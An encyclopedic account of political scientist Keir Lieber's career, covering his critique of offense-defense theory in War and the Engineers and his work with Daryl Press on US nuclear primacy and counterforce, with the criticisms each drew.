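# Keir Lieber's career and his work on nuclear weapons

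## Training, first posts and the book on technology and war (to 2005)

Keir A. Lieber is a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, military technology and the causes of war. He is a professor at Georgetown University in Washington, where he belongs to both the government department and the School of Foreign Service. His Georgetown staff page, *Keir Lieber*, lists two books that present his own arguments, one written alone and one with Daryl Press of Dartmouth College, who has worked with him on most of his nuclear research. His work is disputed because it contradicts many specialists' view that a country able to strike back after any nuclear attack is safe, and so has much less reason to arm itself further or compete with its rivals. Lieber thinks that great powers have gone on competing in the nuclear age much as they did before it, and that nuclear arsenals are easier to destroy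 than most people assume.

### Deterrence in a world of two countries

Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles, and a single missile can wreck a city. A wants to seize one of B's provinces. B warns that it will respond to an invasion by destroying A's cities. If A believes the warning and cares more about its cities than about the province, it doesn't invade. Deterrence means preventing an attack in this way, by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it.

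To get around the threat, A has to destroy B's missiles on the ground. A nuclear attack made before the other side has used its nuclear weapons is called a first strike, and an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities or economy, is called counterforce. A's strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose B has 100 missiles and A has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five missiles survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. Even at 99 percent per missile, A has only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

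If B has enough missiles left to retaliate, it has a survivable force. If each country could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If B has ten missiles instead of 100, the same 95 percent gives A a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. The missiles' chances of survival may not be independent either, since an attacker who works out how B hides one launcher may have worked out how it hides the rest.

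### From Wisconsin to Notre Dame

Lieber took his BA at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1992. The dates that follow come from the encyclopedia.com entry *Lieber, Keir A. 1970–*. He was an editorial assistant at the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1993 and a research assistant at the Henry L. Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, in 1993–94. He then took an MA (1996) and a PhD (2000) at the University of Chicago, where he coordinated the workshop of the Program on International Security Policy for a year. He was a research fellow at the Brookings Institution in 1999–2000 and a visiting assistant professor in Georgetown's Security Studies Program in 2000–01. Notre Dame hired him as an assistant professor of political science in 2001, and he later took a permanent post at Georgetown.

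Lieber published his first major article in the summer of 2000, while he was at Brookings, and a book on the same subject five years later. In both, he criticizes a general theory about weapons. The idea that nuclear weapons have a calming effect is only one application of that theory.

### The theory he set out to refute

Offense-defense theory holds that war is likelier when technology favours attackers and less likely when it favours defenders. Its modern form goes back to George Quester and Robert Jervis in the late 1970s. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, gives a proponent's account of the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

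1. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own security.
2. A neighbour's power is dangerous only so far as the neighbour can turn it into conquest. A rich state behind mountains threatens nobody much.
3. How easily it can do so depends on the relative cost of attack and defence. The offense-defense balance is the amount a state must invest in attacking forces to offset what its opponent invests in defending ones.
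4. New technology shifts that cost, and shifts it for everyone, because inventions spread. As a rule, mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender.
5. Leaders respond. When attack is cheap they adopt offensive strategies and wars become more frequent; when defence is cheap they can afford to sit still and cooperate.

The theory appeals to people who want fewer wars because it suggests that governments could prevent some by limiting the right weapons, or simply by learning that attacking is not worthwhile.

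Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, made the boldest claim for offense-defense theory: war is "far more likely" when conquest is easy, and shifts in the balance have a large effect on the risk. But his balance includes military doctrine, troop positions, geography, the popularity of regimes, alliances, and whether neutral states tend to side with the weak or the strong, as well as technology. Lieber was one of several critics who objected that a variable this broad is impossible to measure and comes close to making the theory true by definition. If "conquest is easy" already means that the victim is weak, badly placed and without allies, it is unsurprising that other states attack.

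So Lieber tested what he called the "core" of the theory, the narrow version in which technology alone sets the balance. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined four "watershed" developments since 1850: railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Cornell University Press published the longer treatment, *War and the Engineers*, in December 2005, according to Notre Dame's announcement, *Professor publishes book on politics, technology, causes of war* (Chapla 2005).

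### Four technologies

The theory holds only if technology really makes attack or defence easier on the battlefield and leaders' beliefs about that technology affect whether they go to war. Lieber checks both conditions. In a review of *War and the Engineers*, Pavelec (2009) describes this as the book's distinction between military and political outcomes. Two of the cases concern mobility and two concern firepower, so the theory gives a clear prediction for each.

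Railways let nineteenth-century states mobilise faster and move far more men and supplies. Lieber finds that this mobility could serve defence as well as attack. Defenders could also bring up reserves by rail, and invaders had to do without trains wherever the retreating side had torn up the track. The wars in which Prussia unified Germany between 1864 and 1871 seem at first to confirm that mobility favours attackers, but Lieber does not find that the supposed advantage of attack pushed states into them.

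The theory makes the opposite prediction for rifled small arms and artillery. Their firepower made open ground deadly to cross, so defenders should have gained an advantage and leaders should have held back, but in 1914 they did not. Proponents' well-known answer is that the leaders misread the technology. Van Evera and Jack Snyder both wrote in 1984 of a "cult of the offensive" that gripped Europe before the First World War. Lynn-Jones notes that the war became a favourite case for the theory partly because so much evidence survives of what leaders believed.

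Lieber contests it on both levels. On the battlefield, he argues, troops learned to get past heavy fire by using cover. He returned to the question of beliefs in 2007. *The New History of World War I* argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", wanting to dominate the continent and expecting a long and bloody fight. If he is right, the misperception defence fails in the case it was built for, because the Germans would have seen the strength of the defence and attacked anyway. The historical point remained in dispute, and Snyder replied in *Correspondence* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008).

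The tank, working with infantry and other arms, ended the deadlock of the trenches, so the theory predicts an advantage for attackers and a greater risk of war. Germany's early victories in the Second World War are the usual example. According to Damon Coletta's review of *War and the Engineers* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber dates the sudden debut of blitzkrieg, the fast armoured breakthrough, to the Battle of France in May 1940. Germany had been at war for eight months by then, so on that dating, confidence in blitzkrieg could not have led Hitler to start the war. Coletta thinks this debut is too sudden and cites work by Adam Stulberg and Michael Salomone that traces German reorganisation and experiment throughout the interwar years. If German planners trusted their armour before September 1939, the case for the theory is somewhat stronger.

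But Van Evera's own treatment of the period raises doubts. Lynn-Jones points out that he rated prewar beliefs as close to reality because he let two errors cancel out, Germany's exaggerated faith in the diplomatic power of the offense and other countries' exaggerated faith in the military power of the defense.

Most proponents regard nuclear weapons as the clearest defensive advantage in history. They call the weapons defensive, even though nobody can shield a city from a large nuclear attack, because a state that conquers the owner of a survivable force is likely to be destroyed itself, so even a weak country can hold off a strong one. Van Evera concluded that conquest among great powers had become "virtually impossible". If so, the United States and the Soviet Union should have been able to relax.

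Lieber finds that they did not, and that nuclear firepower left states able to press their rivals through brinkmanship, deliberately raising the risk of war to make the other side back down. Lynn-Jones, who is sympathetic to the theory, cites Lieber's article and grants that the evidence here is "mixed, at best". The superpowers never fought each other directly, and the Cold War ended peacefully. But wars involving smaller states were frequent, and the superpowers ran an arms race that makes little sense if defence already had the advantage.

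This is also where Lieber's conclusion looks most open to challenge. He wrote in 2000 that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war". The arms race is good evidence that nuclear weapons did not end competition, but it is much weaker evidence about war. Great-power war, which the theory is chiefly meant to explain, did not happen, though other causes may account for that. Still, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper first presented in 1995, James Fearon briefly checked the theory against European wars and counted the nuclear revolution as one of only two facts in its favour. He judged the overall support "decidedly mixed", which counts against Van Evera's bold version of the theory but is a milder verdict than Lieber's. Lieber's four cases can show that leaders in particular crises were concerned with other things, but they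 show less well whether war becomes rarer over centuries when defence is strong, because there are few decisions to study when no war starts.

As an alternative to the theory, Lieber sketches what he calls "technological opportunism". According to Coletta, it rests on a view of politics in which states compete when the balance of power gives them a chance to gain influence, whatever weapons exist at the time.

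### Reception

Most reviewers thought Lieber's case against the theory succeeded. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that Lieber had refuted it "correctly" and "comprehensively", though he found the chapter on nuclear weapons "rather convoluted". Joseph Kechichian, in *Perspectives on Political Science*, considered the treatment of the nuclear revolution the strongest part of the book. Pavelec recommended the book highly but objected to its title, since it is not really about war itself or about engineers. The publisher's page for *War and the Engineers* also carries warm endorsements from Richard Betts and Stephen Biddle, but both were already inclined to agree with him. Betts had mocked Van Evera's balance as a "gross megavariable", and Biddle's research credits battlefield success more to how skilfully armies use their forces than to their equipment.

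Coletta, who teaches at the US Air Force Academy, was persuaded by most of it but raised the two most damaging objections. The first is that Lieber does not test Van Evera's theory as Van Evera defines it. Van Evera treats equipment together with the doctrine for using it, while Lieber separates them because equipment is easier to measure and because, he argues, powerful militaries soon work out the best use of what they have. The second reason is an empirical claim, and a shaky one if some armies take decades to learn what others already know. Coletta's other objection concerns the balance of power, which Lieber puts in technology's place. Like the offense-defense balance, it depends on skill, geography and domestic unity, and scholars find it just as hard to measure, so a critic who rejects the offense-defense balance as vague should have similar doubts about the balance of power.

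Lynn-Jones wrote the fullest defence of the theory to engage with Lieber's article. He edited *International Security*, which had published the article. His paper drew on a September 2000 conference at Harvard that included both advocates and sceptics of the theory, among them Lieber and Press. One participant, Dan Reiter, said it was time to give up the theory because it lacked evidence. Van Evera challenged his critics to find the errors in his coding of the historical record.

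Lynn-Jones answers a complaint that runs through Lieber's book, that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. He says the theory doesn't require this because the balance depends on the relative cost of attack and defence, and a tank can serve both sides and still make attack cheaper than it was. He suggests measuring the balance at the US Army's training centre in California. A commander would get a fixed budget to defend a position, and an attacking commander would spend more and more until he won, say, 90 percent of the time. Repeating the exercise every year would show how the balance changes. This is a good answer to the charge that the concept has no meaning, but it is of little use for finding out what anyone believed in 1914.

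His broader argument is that there are several offense-defense theories, with different causes and different things to explain, so refuting the technological one does not refute the others. He concedes a good deal about the technological version, including that politics, skill and relative power may often matter more and that the balance may have a strong effect only at the extremes. He still thinks it "too early to write an obituary." The nearest thing to an extreme he can find is the nuclear case, because he thinks technology has made "invulnerable retaliatory forces" possible. Within a few months of the book's appearance, Lieber and Press argued in print that Russia's and China's forces were not invulnerable.

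## The claim of American nuclear primacy and the reaction to it (2006 to 2009)

Daryl Press was teaching at the University of Pennsylvania when he and Lieber made that argument, and he had moved to Dartmouth by the following winter. He too had recently published a book, *Calculating Credibility*, about how leaders judge military threats. The two began gathering data about two years before they published their argument, according to *Professor stirs nuclear discussion* (2006), an article in Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer. Press told the paper that he wanted to open up debate about American nuclear policy.

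Lieber and Press published the argument twice in the spring of 2006. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press 2006) appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine that many officials read. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press 2006), in *International Security*, is the longer version with footnotes.

### The claim and its three grounds

They use "nuclear primacy" to mean one state's ability to destroy its rivals' long-range nuclear forces in a first strike, leaving those rivals unable to retaliate. They think the United States had it in the 1950s and lost it in the early 1960s, when Soviet forces became too large and varied to destroy. After that neither side could disarm the other, a condition they call nuclear stalemate. In 2006 they wrote that the United States again stood "on the verge of attaining nuclear primacy". They thought a disarming strike would "probably soon" be possible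 against Russia and was already possible against China.

Their first argument was that American weapons had improved. The navy had given its submarines the more accurate Trident II missile, often with a more powerful warhead. The air force was moving warheads from its retired MX missiles onto its Minuteman missiles, whose guidance it had upgraded. Its B-52 bombers now carried nuclear cruise missiles that Russian and Chinese radar probably could not detect. The submarine missile mattered most. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen 2006), a critique of the two articles, explains that a Cold War attacker had to choose between speed and accuracy. Land-based missiles could destroy a silo, the reinforced underground shaft that protects a missile, but took 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, long enough for the other side to launch. Submarine missiles could arrive in about 15 minutes, but they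 could not reliably destroy silos until the Trident II.

Russia's forces, meanwhile, had decayed. Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Its submarines had made about 60 patrols in 1990 but by then made only about two a year, so most of the time all nine were in port. Its truck-mounted mobile missiles rarely left their bases, although they were safe only when they did. Its satellites had never reliably detected missiles launched from submarines, and its radar network had a gap facing the Pacific.

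China's nuclear forces were small and slow to change. According to the American estimates that Lieber and Press used, China had 18 ICBMs, all in fixed positions. It kept the missiles unfuelled and stored their warheads separately, and fuelling took about two hours. It had no working missile submarine and no advanced warning system. A mobile missile, the DF-31, had been in development since the 1980s, but it could reach the mainland United States only from China's far northeast, so an attacker would know where to look.

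### The attack model

Lieber and Press modelled an attack on Russia rather than China because Russia would be harder to disarm. They assumed the United States would strike without warning while Russia's forces were at normal peacetime readiness, with submarines in port and mobile missiles in their garrisons. They assigned the most accurate American weapons to the most hardened targets, and the fastest to the Russian weapons that could launch soonest. They also assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, so that the first blow would come with almost no notice. They left out attacks on Russia's leaders and communications, which a real plan might well include.

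*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters about the longer article, gives the plan's scale as 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target. More than 350 deployed American warheads would remain ready for immediate use, and over 1,000 would be operational within days.

The result was "a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine, and ICBM." Lieber and Press didn't put a number on "good chance" in the *Foreign Affairs* article. They reported that the whole Russian arsenal would still be destroyed if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. They presented these as separate changes and didn't say what would happen if two or three were combined. They also wrote that success would not be guaranteed and that such an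 attack was unlikely.

The calculation rests on standard formulas that analysts have used for decades. The textbook formula for one warhead and one silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)^2)

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. It grows with the power of the warhead and shrinks with the hardness of the silo. The median miss distance is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If the two distances are equal, the warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo. Because the formula squares the ratio of the two distances, small gains in accuracy make a large difference to that chance.

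Take a made-up case in which the lethal radius is twice the median miss distance. A warhead that arrives and explodes then destroys its silo 94 percent of the time. If only 80 percent of warheads work, the figure drops to 75 percent. Sending two at each silo brings it back to 94 percent, provided their failures are independent. Against 100 silos, the results are:

| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying a given silo | Average number of silos surviving | Chance that none survives |
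|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25 | practically zero |
| 2 | 94% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.4 | 68% |

Two warheads per silo could be enough to cripple the enemy's missile force, but six surviving missiles could destroy six cities. An attacker who wants to avoid any retaliation needs four warheads per silo and still fails about one time in three. The odds are worse if a whole batch of warheads has the same faulty fuse, because sending more from that batch helps very little.

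Lieber and Press agreed with critics of missile defence that no American system could stop a full Russian attack. But they argued that even a mediocre one might stop the handful of missiles left after a first strike, so it would mainly help an attacker.

### Moscow's response

The *Foreign Affairs* article caused an uproar in Russia. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow reported in the cable *U.S. NUCLEAR PRIMACY ARTICLE HITS A NERVE* (2006) that a deputy foreign minister and a Kremlin adviser had raised the article with the American ambassador, William Burns. Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, called it "not serious". The commander of the rocket forces promised missiles that could beat any defence. Vladimir Dvorkin, a former defence ministry official, thought the article exaggerated Russia's inability to deter an attack but was more accurate about the general decline of its forces.

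Many Russians took the article as a message from Washington. Alexei Arbatov, a former deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, told the embassy that publication in *Foreign Affairs* made it seem like a "semi-official statement". According to Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006), Sergei Karaganov, a prominent strategist, suggested that the article was meant to provoke Russia into wasting money on arms. Gideon Rose, the magazine's managing editor, told The Observer that the idea of deliberate coercion was ridiculous, though the strength of the response had surprised him.

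Yegor Gaidar, a liberal former prime minister, attacked the article in the *Financial Times* for its political effects. He wrote that anyone who wanted to push Russia and China into cooperating on missile and nuclear technology could hardly have found a better way. Lieber and Press answered two days later in a letter, reproduced on the analyst Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). They pointed out that Gaidar had not rebutted any of their main claims and was blaming the messenger. This was partly fair, but Gaidar was objecting to the effect that publishing the article would have in Russia, and his objection could be justified even if every number was right.

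It is harder to say whether the article changed Russian policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* reported that President Putin promised more spending on weapons after the article appeared, and that Arbatov called for Russia to build about 30 new Topol-M missiles a year instead of eight. But Russian experts told the newspaper that the country's new missiles were a response to President Bush's 2001 decision to leave the treaty limiting missile defences.

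### Could the strike have worked?

Podvig, who was then at Stanford, wrote the most detailed early criticism of the evidence. In *Open to question* (Podvig 2006), his letter to *Foreign Affairs*, he noted that American forces had also shrunk since the Cold War, with 66 percent fewer bombers and half as many ICBMs, so the smaller size of Russia's arsenal did not prove decay. Russia's bombers had taken part in four major exercises in 2005, and the Topol-M had failed only one of its 15 flight tests. Lieber and Press disputed some of this, but their better reply was that most of it didn't matter, because submarines in port are easy to destroy however well their missiles perform in tests.

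The mobile missiles were a more serious problem for Lieber and Press. Podvig thought it a stretch to assume that none were on patrol. Lieber and Press replied on his website that a few experts had told them in interviews that the whole force was at times in garrison. Blair and Chen's own sources said that at least one regiment of nine missiles, and often two, was usually in the field. Neither side could document its claim. Lieber and Press also ran a version of their model with about nine missiles in the field, but they assumed that American satellites had found them all. The attack had to destroy every weapon to succeed, so a single hidden regiment would defeat it, and there was little evidence for assuming that none would be hidden.

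Blair and Chen also argued that arming the American bombers would take at least 12 hours for the first aircraft and about three days for most of the force, in full view of Russian intelligence. They added that public estimates of American missile accuracy differ by 30 percent or more, with Lieber and Press at the optimistic end. If wartime conditions reduced accuracy further, the total error could reach 40 or 50 percent. In the made-up case above, with four warheads aimed at each of 100 silos, a 50 percent longer median miss distance would cut the chance of destroying all the silos from 68 percent to about 3 percent.

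Lieber and Press's argument about radar fared better. In a later post on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig wrote that he could not reproduce the gap they described, and calculated that a missile fired from the Pacific at one Russian base would show up on radar about 12 minutes before impact. But he thought Russia had never had much more warning than this of submarine attacks. Blair and Chen agreed that Trident missiles could now hit before Russia could decide to launch, though by a few minutes at most, and they doubted that any careful planner would rely on this. They estimated that between a handful and some tens of Russian mobile weapons would survive.

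So the articles made a good case that Russia had become far more vulnerable than most people assumed, but they did not establish that the United States could count on destroying its entire arsenal. Their case on China was stronger because its 18 missiles were unfuelled and in known places, which made them much easier to destroy, though an attacker would still have had to be sure there were no others.

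### Did Washington want it?

The *Foreign Affairs* article also claimed that the United States was probably seeking primacy on purpose. The navy was fitting its most common submarine warhead with a fuse that allowed it to explode at ground level, which is useful against silos. The article argued that the need to strike terrorists in caves or the bunkers of small hostile states could not explain the new fuse, because the country already had more than a thousand warheads suitable for such targets. The Bush administration had also declared that it wanted military superiority over any possible rival.

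By May 2006 Burns had privately told Russian officials that the article misrepresented American policy, but the Observer reported that month that no official denial had come. The public denial came in the September/October issue of *Foreign Affairs*. As Blair and Chen summarise the exchange, Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, called the charge "an erroneous inference" and pointed to large cuts in the arsenal and a longstanding policy of deterring attack through retaliation. Keith Payne, a former defence official, added that the United States had retired the MX, its best weapon against silos, and had almost no defences against a counter-attack. Lieber and Press replied that the remaining weapons had become deadlier than retaliation required, and that declassified documents showed planning for pre-emptive strikes as late as 1969.

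Podvig thought Lieber and Press had answered Flory and Payne well but were still wrong about American intentions. He wrote on his website that an ability to disarm Russia was just as real and dangerous if nobody had planned it, and that the original article would have been stronger if it had stressed this. Tom Sauer, one of the correspondents in *International Security*, suggested that such an ability could arise unplanned because weapons laboratories and mid-level officials had protected their programmes after the Cold War and President Clinton's administration had not overruled them.

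Blair and Chen drew on their knowledge of the war plans. American planners had aimed to destroy 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets, sometimes assigning dozens of warheads to a single target. In 1991 the plan still aimed 69 warheads at one radar near Moscow. This goal was aggressive and often required striking before Soviet missiles landed, but as the table shows, it fell far short of destroying everything. The planners wanted to limit the damage from a war and thought a disarming strike was unachievable. On this reading, Lieber and Press were right that the United States had never been content with simple retaliation, but the evidence for a deliberate plan to regain primacy was weak.

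### What primacy would be worth

The letters in *International Security* dealt mainly with politics. Jeffrey Lantis pointed out that American superiority had not stopped Iran or North Korea from pursuing nuclear programmes, or slowed China's military growth. Sauer argued that a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons meant the threat was not credible, and that one accurate weapon certain to survive is enough to deter an attack. Safranchuk, in Moscow, argued similarly that near-perfect superiority gains Americans nothing if losing a single large city is unacceptable to them. He also expected Russia to rebuild its forces and restore MAD if it ever came to believe in American primacy.

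James Wirtz objected that no American president would have a reason to attack in quiet times, when Russia's forces are exposed. In a crisis a president might have a reason, but by then Russia would have sent submarines to sea and moved its mobile missiles. He also complained that by assuming Russia could not launch in time, Lieber and Press had granted the United States success "before even beginning the analysis." Using an earlier study, he estimated that even a successful attack would kill or injure around 25 million Russians.

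Lieber and Press replied that none of the letters challenged their finding about American capability, which seems to contradict what Wirtz wrote. They gave a fuller answer on the timing problem, arguing that dispersal might not protect Russia for long if American tracking improved, and that China in 2006 could not save its forces by alerting them. Press had told readers of Podvig's website that the American improvements were probably meant for China. In a war over Taiwan, China might hurry to fuel or move its missiles for protection, the United States might mistake this for preparations to attack, and each would then have a reason to shoot first. This danger exists if Chinese leaders fear a perfect first strike, even if the United States could not carry one out. Blair and Chen accepted much of the logic, but noted that once missiles have dispersed safely, both sides have less reason to hurry.

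As evidence that primacy can bring benefits, Lieber and Press cited the crises over Berlin from 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, when an American advantage helped make the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev back down. By their own account, though, the Soviets put missiles in Cuba because they wanted to escape that advantage. To show that leaders will risk losing a city, they listed the gambles of the two world wars, starting with Germany's in 1914. The German case supports their argument most if Lieber is right that German leaders did not expect a quick victory. If they did expect one, their gamble is weak evidence of how leaders behave when they can foresee the losses. Lieber and Press have a stronger example in the American planners of the 1950s, who accepted some risk of nuclear retaliation and changed their plans only when they expected to lose several cities.

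Lieber and Press did not conclude that primacy was good. The *Foreign Affairs* article says the benefits might exceed the risks if the United States wanted to remain dominant everywhere, but would not if it chose a more restrained foreign policy. Press told Podvig's readers that he favoured restraint.

Blair and Chen thought past events already counted against the theory that vulnerability breeds arms races and crises. Russia's patrols had collapsed when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its silos had been exposed since about then, so the trouble should have begun in the 1990s. It had not. China had lived with far worse odds for forty years without racing to catch up. This is a strong point against any claim that vulnerability quickly produces a build-up. But Russia in the 1990s was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington, which made the predicted trouble less likely in that period.

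### Russian and Chinese forces since

According to the articles, Russia's land-based force could fall to as few as 150 ICBMs by 2010. A recent count in Common Dreams lists 333, about half of them mobile, along with 67 bombers and 12 submarines carrying 192 missiles. Newer Borei submarines are replacing the older ones.

China's nuclear forces have changed far more. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads and had finished, or nearly finished, about 350 new ICBM silos. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the American government expected the United States to face "two major nuclear powers" by the 2030s. Lieber and Press had doubted that China would have a survivable force within a decade, but Press had also predicted that China would respond more vigorously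 than Russia, and it did. Blair and Chen had stressed China's indifference to nuclear superiority, which now looks like the weaker forecast. But they had also written that Chinese strategists worried more about American conventional missiles and missile defences than about a nuclear first strike, and the build-up is consistent with those fears too.

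## Georgetown and the argument that nuclear forces are easier to destroy (2009 to 2019)

Lieber moved from Notre Dame to Georgetown in 2009. He took a joint appointment in the School of Foreign Service and the Department of Government, where his father, Robert Lieber, had long been a professor. In 2015 he joined the first class of Andrew Carnegie Fellows, with a project called "Nuclear Weapons and the New Era of Strategic Instability". He later became director of Georgetown's Center for Security Studies, although his Carnegie Corporation of New York profile lists that title beside the 2015 award.

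Lieber succeeded Bruce Hoffman, who had led the center for seven years, as director of the center and its Security Studies Program. He ran the programme from 2018 to 2022, according to the biography in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), SMA's summary of a talk he and Press gave to a Pentagon research programme. The job covered more than 400 students, close to 100 faculty and almost a dozen staff, according to Georgetown University's announcement. Lieber said he wanted to hire new faculty, enlarge the postdoctoral programme, encourage undergraduates to do research and work more with government and business. He complained that parts of academia had become overspecialised, and said that security scholars owed the public research on real policy problems, written in clear language. He and Press also founded the Strategic Forces Bootcamp with Sandia National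 Laboratories.

### A broader argument

In 2006 Lieber and Press had written mainly about America's advantage over Russia and China. Over the next decade they extended the argument to nuclear forces in general and explained why the United States might need to destroy some of them. Their worry was coercive nuclear escalation, in which a country losing a conventional war uses or threatens nuclear weapons to make its stronger opponent stop. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, point out that leaders who lose a war to the United States usually face prison or death, so they may take a nuclear gamble that would make no sense in peacetime. From the mid-1960s until the end of the Cold War, NATO itself planned to escalate this way if the Soviets invaded. If the United States could destroy the arsenal, such a leader might be persuaded to accept defeat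 and a safe exit.

They also revised their account of American intentions. After years of conversations with officials and officers, they still thought the United States was seeking the ability to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, but they now saw nuclear weapons as only one part of that effort, alongside missile defence, submarine hunting, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. They renamed the goal "strategic primacy". This account is easier to defend than the 2006 version, since the government openly runs programmes for defeating other countries' weapons of mass destruction.

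Lieber and Press made the technical case in *The New Era of Counterforce*, published in *International Security* in spring 2017. Lieber also presented it under the same title to the American Physical Society. Countries protect nuclear weapons through hardening (reinforcing their shelters), concealment (hiding or moving them) and redundancy (having many weapons of several kinds). Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardening ineffective, that better sensors are making concealment less effective, and that arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy. They expect rich countries to keep their forces safe at some cost, and poorer countries with advanced enemies to struggle to do so.

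The article challenged the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that survivable arsenals make their owners secure and so should reduce competition among them. If a force that is safe today can become vulnerable later, its owner has good reason to keep competing.

### Accuracy against hardening

Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a shorter version that the journal *Physics and Society* published in January 2018, give the chance that one American warhead destroys a hardened silo:

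| Launched from | 1985 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 54% | about 75% |
| Submarine | under 10% | about 80% |

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center policy brief of May 2017, had put the current submarine figure at about 90 percent. Both 80 and 90 percent show an enormous improvement, but the difference matters to anyone planning a disarming strike. If two warheads were fired at each of 200 silos, about two silos would survive at 90 percent and about eight at 80 percent.

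Cold War planners could not make up for a warhead's poor odds of destroying a silo by sending many at the same target, because the explosions would destroy the warheads coming in behind, a problem called fratricide. A second warhead had to arrive at least three to five seconds after the first to escape its heat, radiation and blast. But six to eight seconds after a ground-level explosion, the debris formed a dust cloud that could wreck anything flying through it. That left time for about two warheads per silo.

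Lieber and Press argue that accuracy removes most of this problem. A warhead that explodes near a silo without destroying it raises dust that shields the silo from the next warhead, but a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, Lieber and Press's figures imply that about a quarter of land-based warheads and virtually all submarine warheads would have missed in 1985, and that none would today. If breakdowns are the only remaining failures, a planner can compensate by aiming a third and fourth warhead at the same silo.

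In their model, a 1985 strike with two land-based warheads on each of 200 silos leaves 42 intact, as the 54 percent figure implies. They write that a comparable strike in 2018 "could destroy every hardened silo." The calculation above shows that two warheads per silo at 80 percent would not be enough. If failures were independent, four warheads per silo would leave an average of 0.3 silos intact and destroy all 200 about 73 percent of the time.

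Replacing failed missiles would improve the odds further. American crews can now reassign a failed missile's target to a reserve missile within minutes. The United States added this ability to its land-based launch centres in the 1990s and to its submarines in the early 2000s. It helps only with failures detected in time, and Lieber and Press say they do not know whether American war plans make full use of it.

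They put more weight on a new fuse for submarine warheads. The fuse measures the warhead's altitude during descent and calculates whether it will land short or long. If it will land long, the fuse detonates it higher up, before it passes the target. If it will land short, the fuse detonates it lower, when it is closer. More than half of the warheads on American submarines would otherwise be too weak to destroy silos, so they estimate that the fuse more than doubles the fleet's counterforce capability.

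They present all this as evidence of a trend and warn that the model leaves out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and the possibility that the victim launches on warning, firing its missiles while the attack is still in the air. Leaving out launch on warning is a very large omission for an attack on Russia.

Two MIT scientists, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, responded in a letter to the journal, which published it with one from the physicist Alvin Saperstein. Carr and MacDonald accepted the technical point about silos but thought it had little strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos and everyone had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that countries also use hardened shelters for aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts. China's roughly 350 new silos have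 since made the point about accuracy more relevant than it was in 2018. Building that many silos also makes an attack harder, since an attacker who wanted four warheads for each would need 1,400.

### Strikes that kill fewer people

Accuracy also lets an attacker use much weaker warheads. Most fallout comes from ground debris that the fireball sucks up and makes radioactive, so an explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground produces very little. At that height, the blast was usually too weak to destroy a hardened target. But a small warhead has a small fireball, so it can explode low enough to destroy the target while the fireball stays off the ground. Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that such strikes would create "virtually no radioactive fallout", and Ludvik reports that they concluded civilian deaths would fall radically.

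A low-fallout strike with weaker warheads depends on almost perfect accuracy. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so a warhead a thousand times weaker must land about ten times closer to its target. The attacker must also know exactly where the target is, and the blast can still kill people who live nearby. In an essay for *Policy Roundtable 1-4 (2016) on U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Gavin, Acton and colleagues), Lieber and Press recommended bombs and cruise missiles because they combine accuracy with adjustable power, but aircraft take far longer to reach their targets than ballistic missiles do. They also suggested considering weaker warheads for ballistic missiles.

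A low-casualty strike is plausible against a few isolated sites in a country like North Korea, but the attack on Russia that Lieber and Press modelled in 2006 was a very different operation, involving thousands of warheads.

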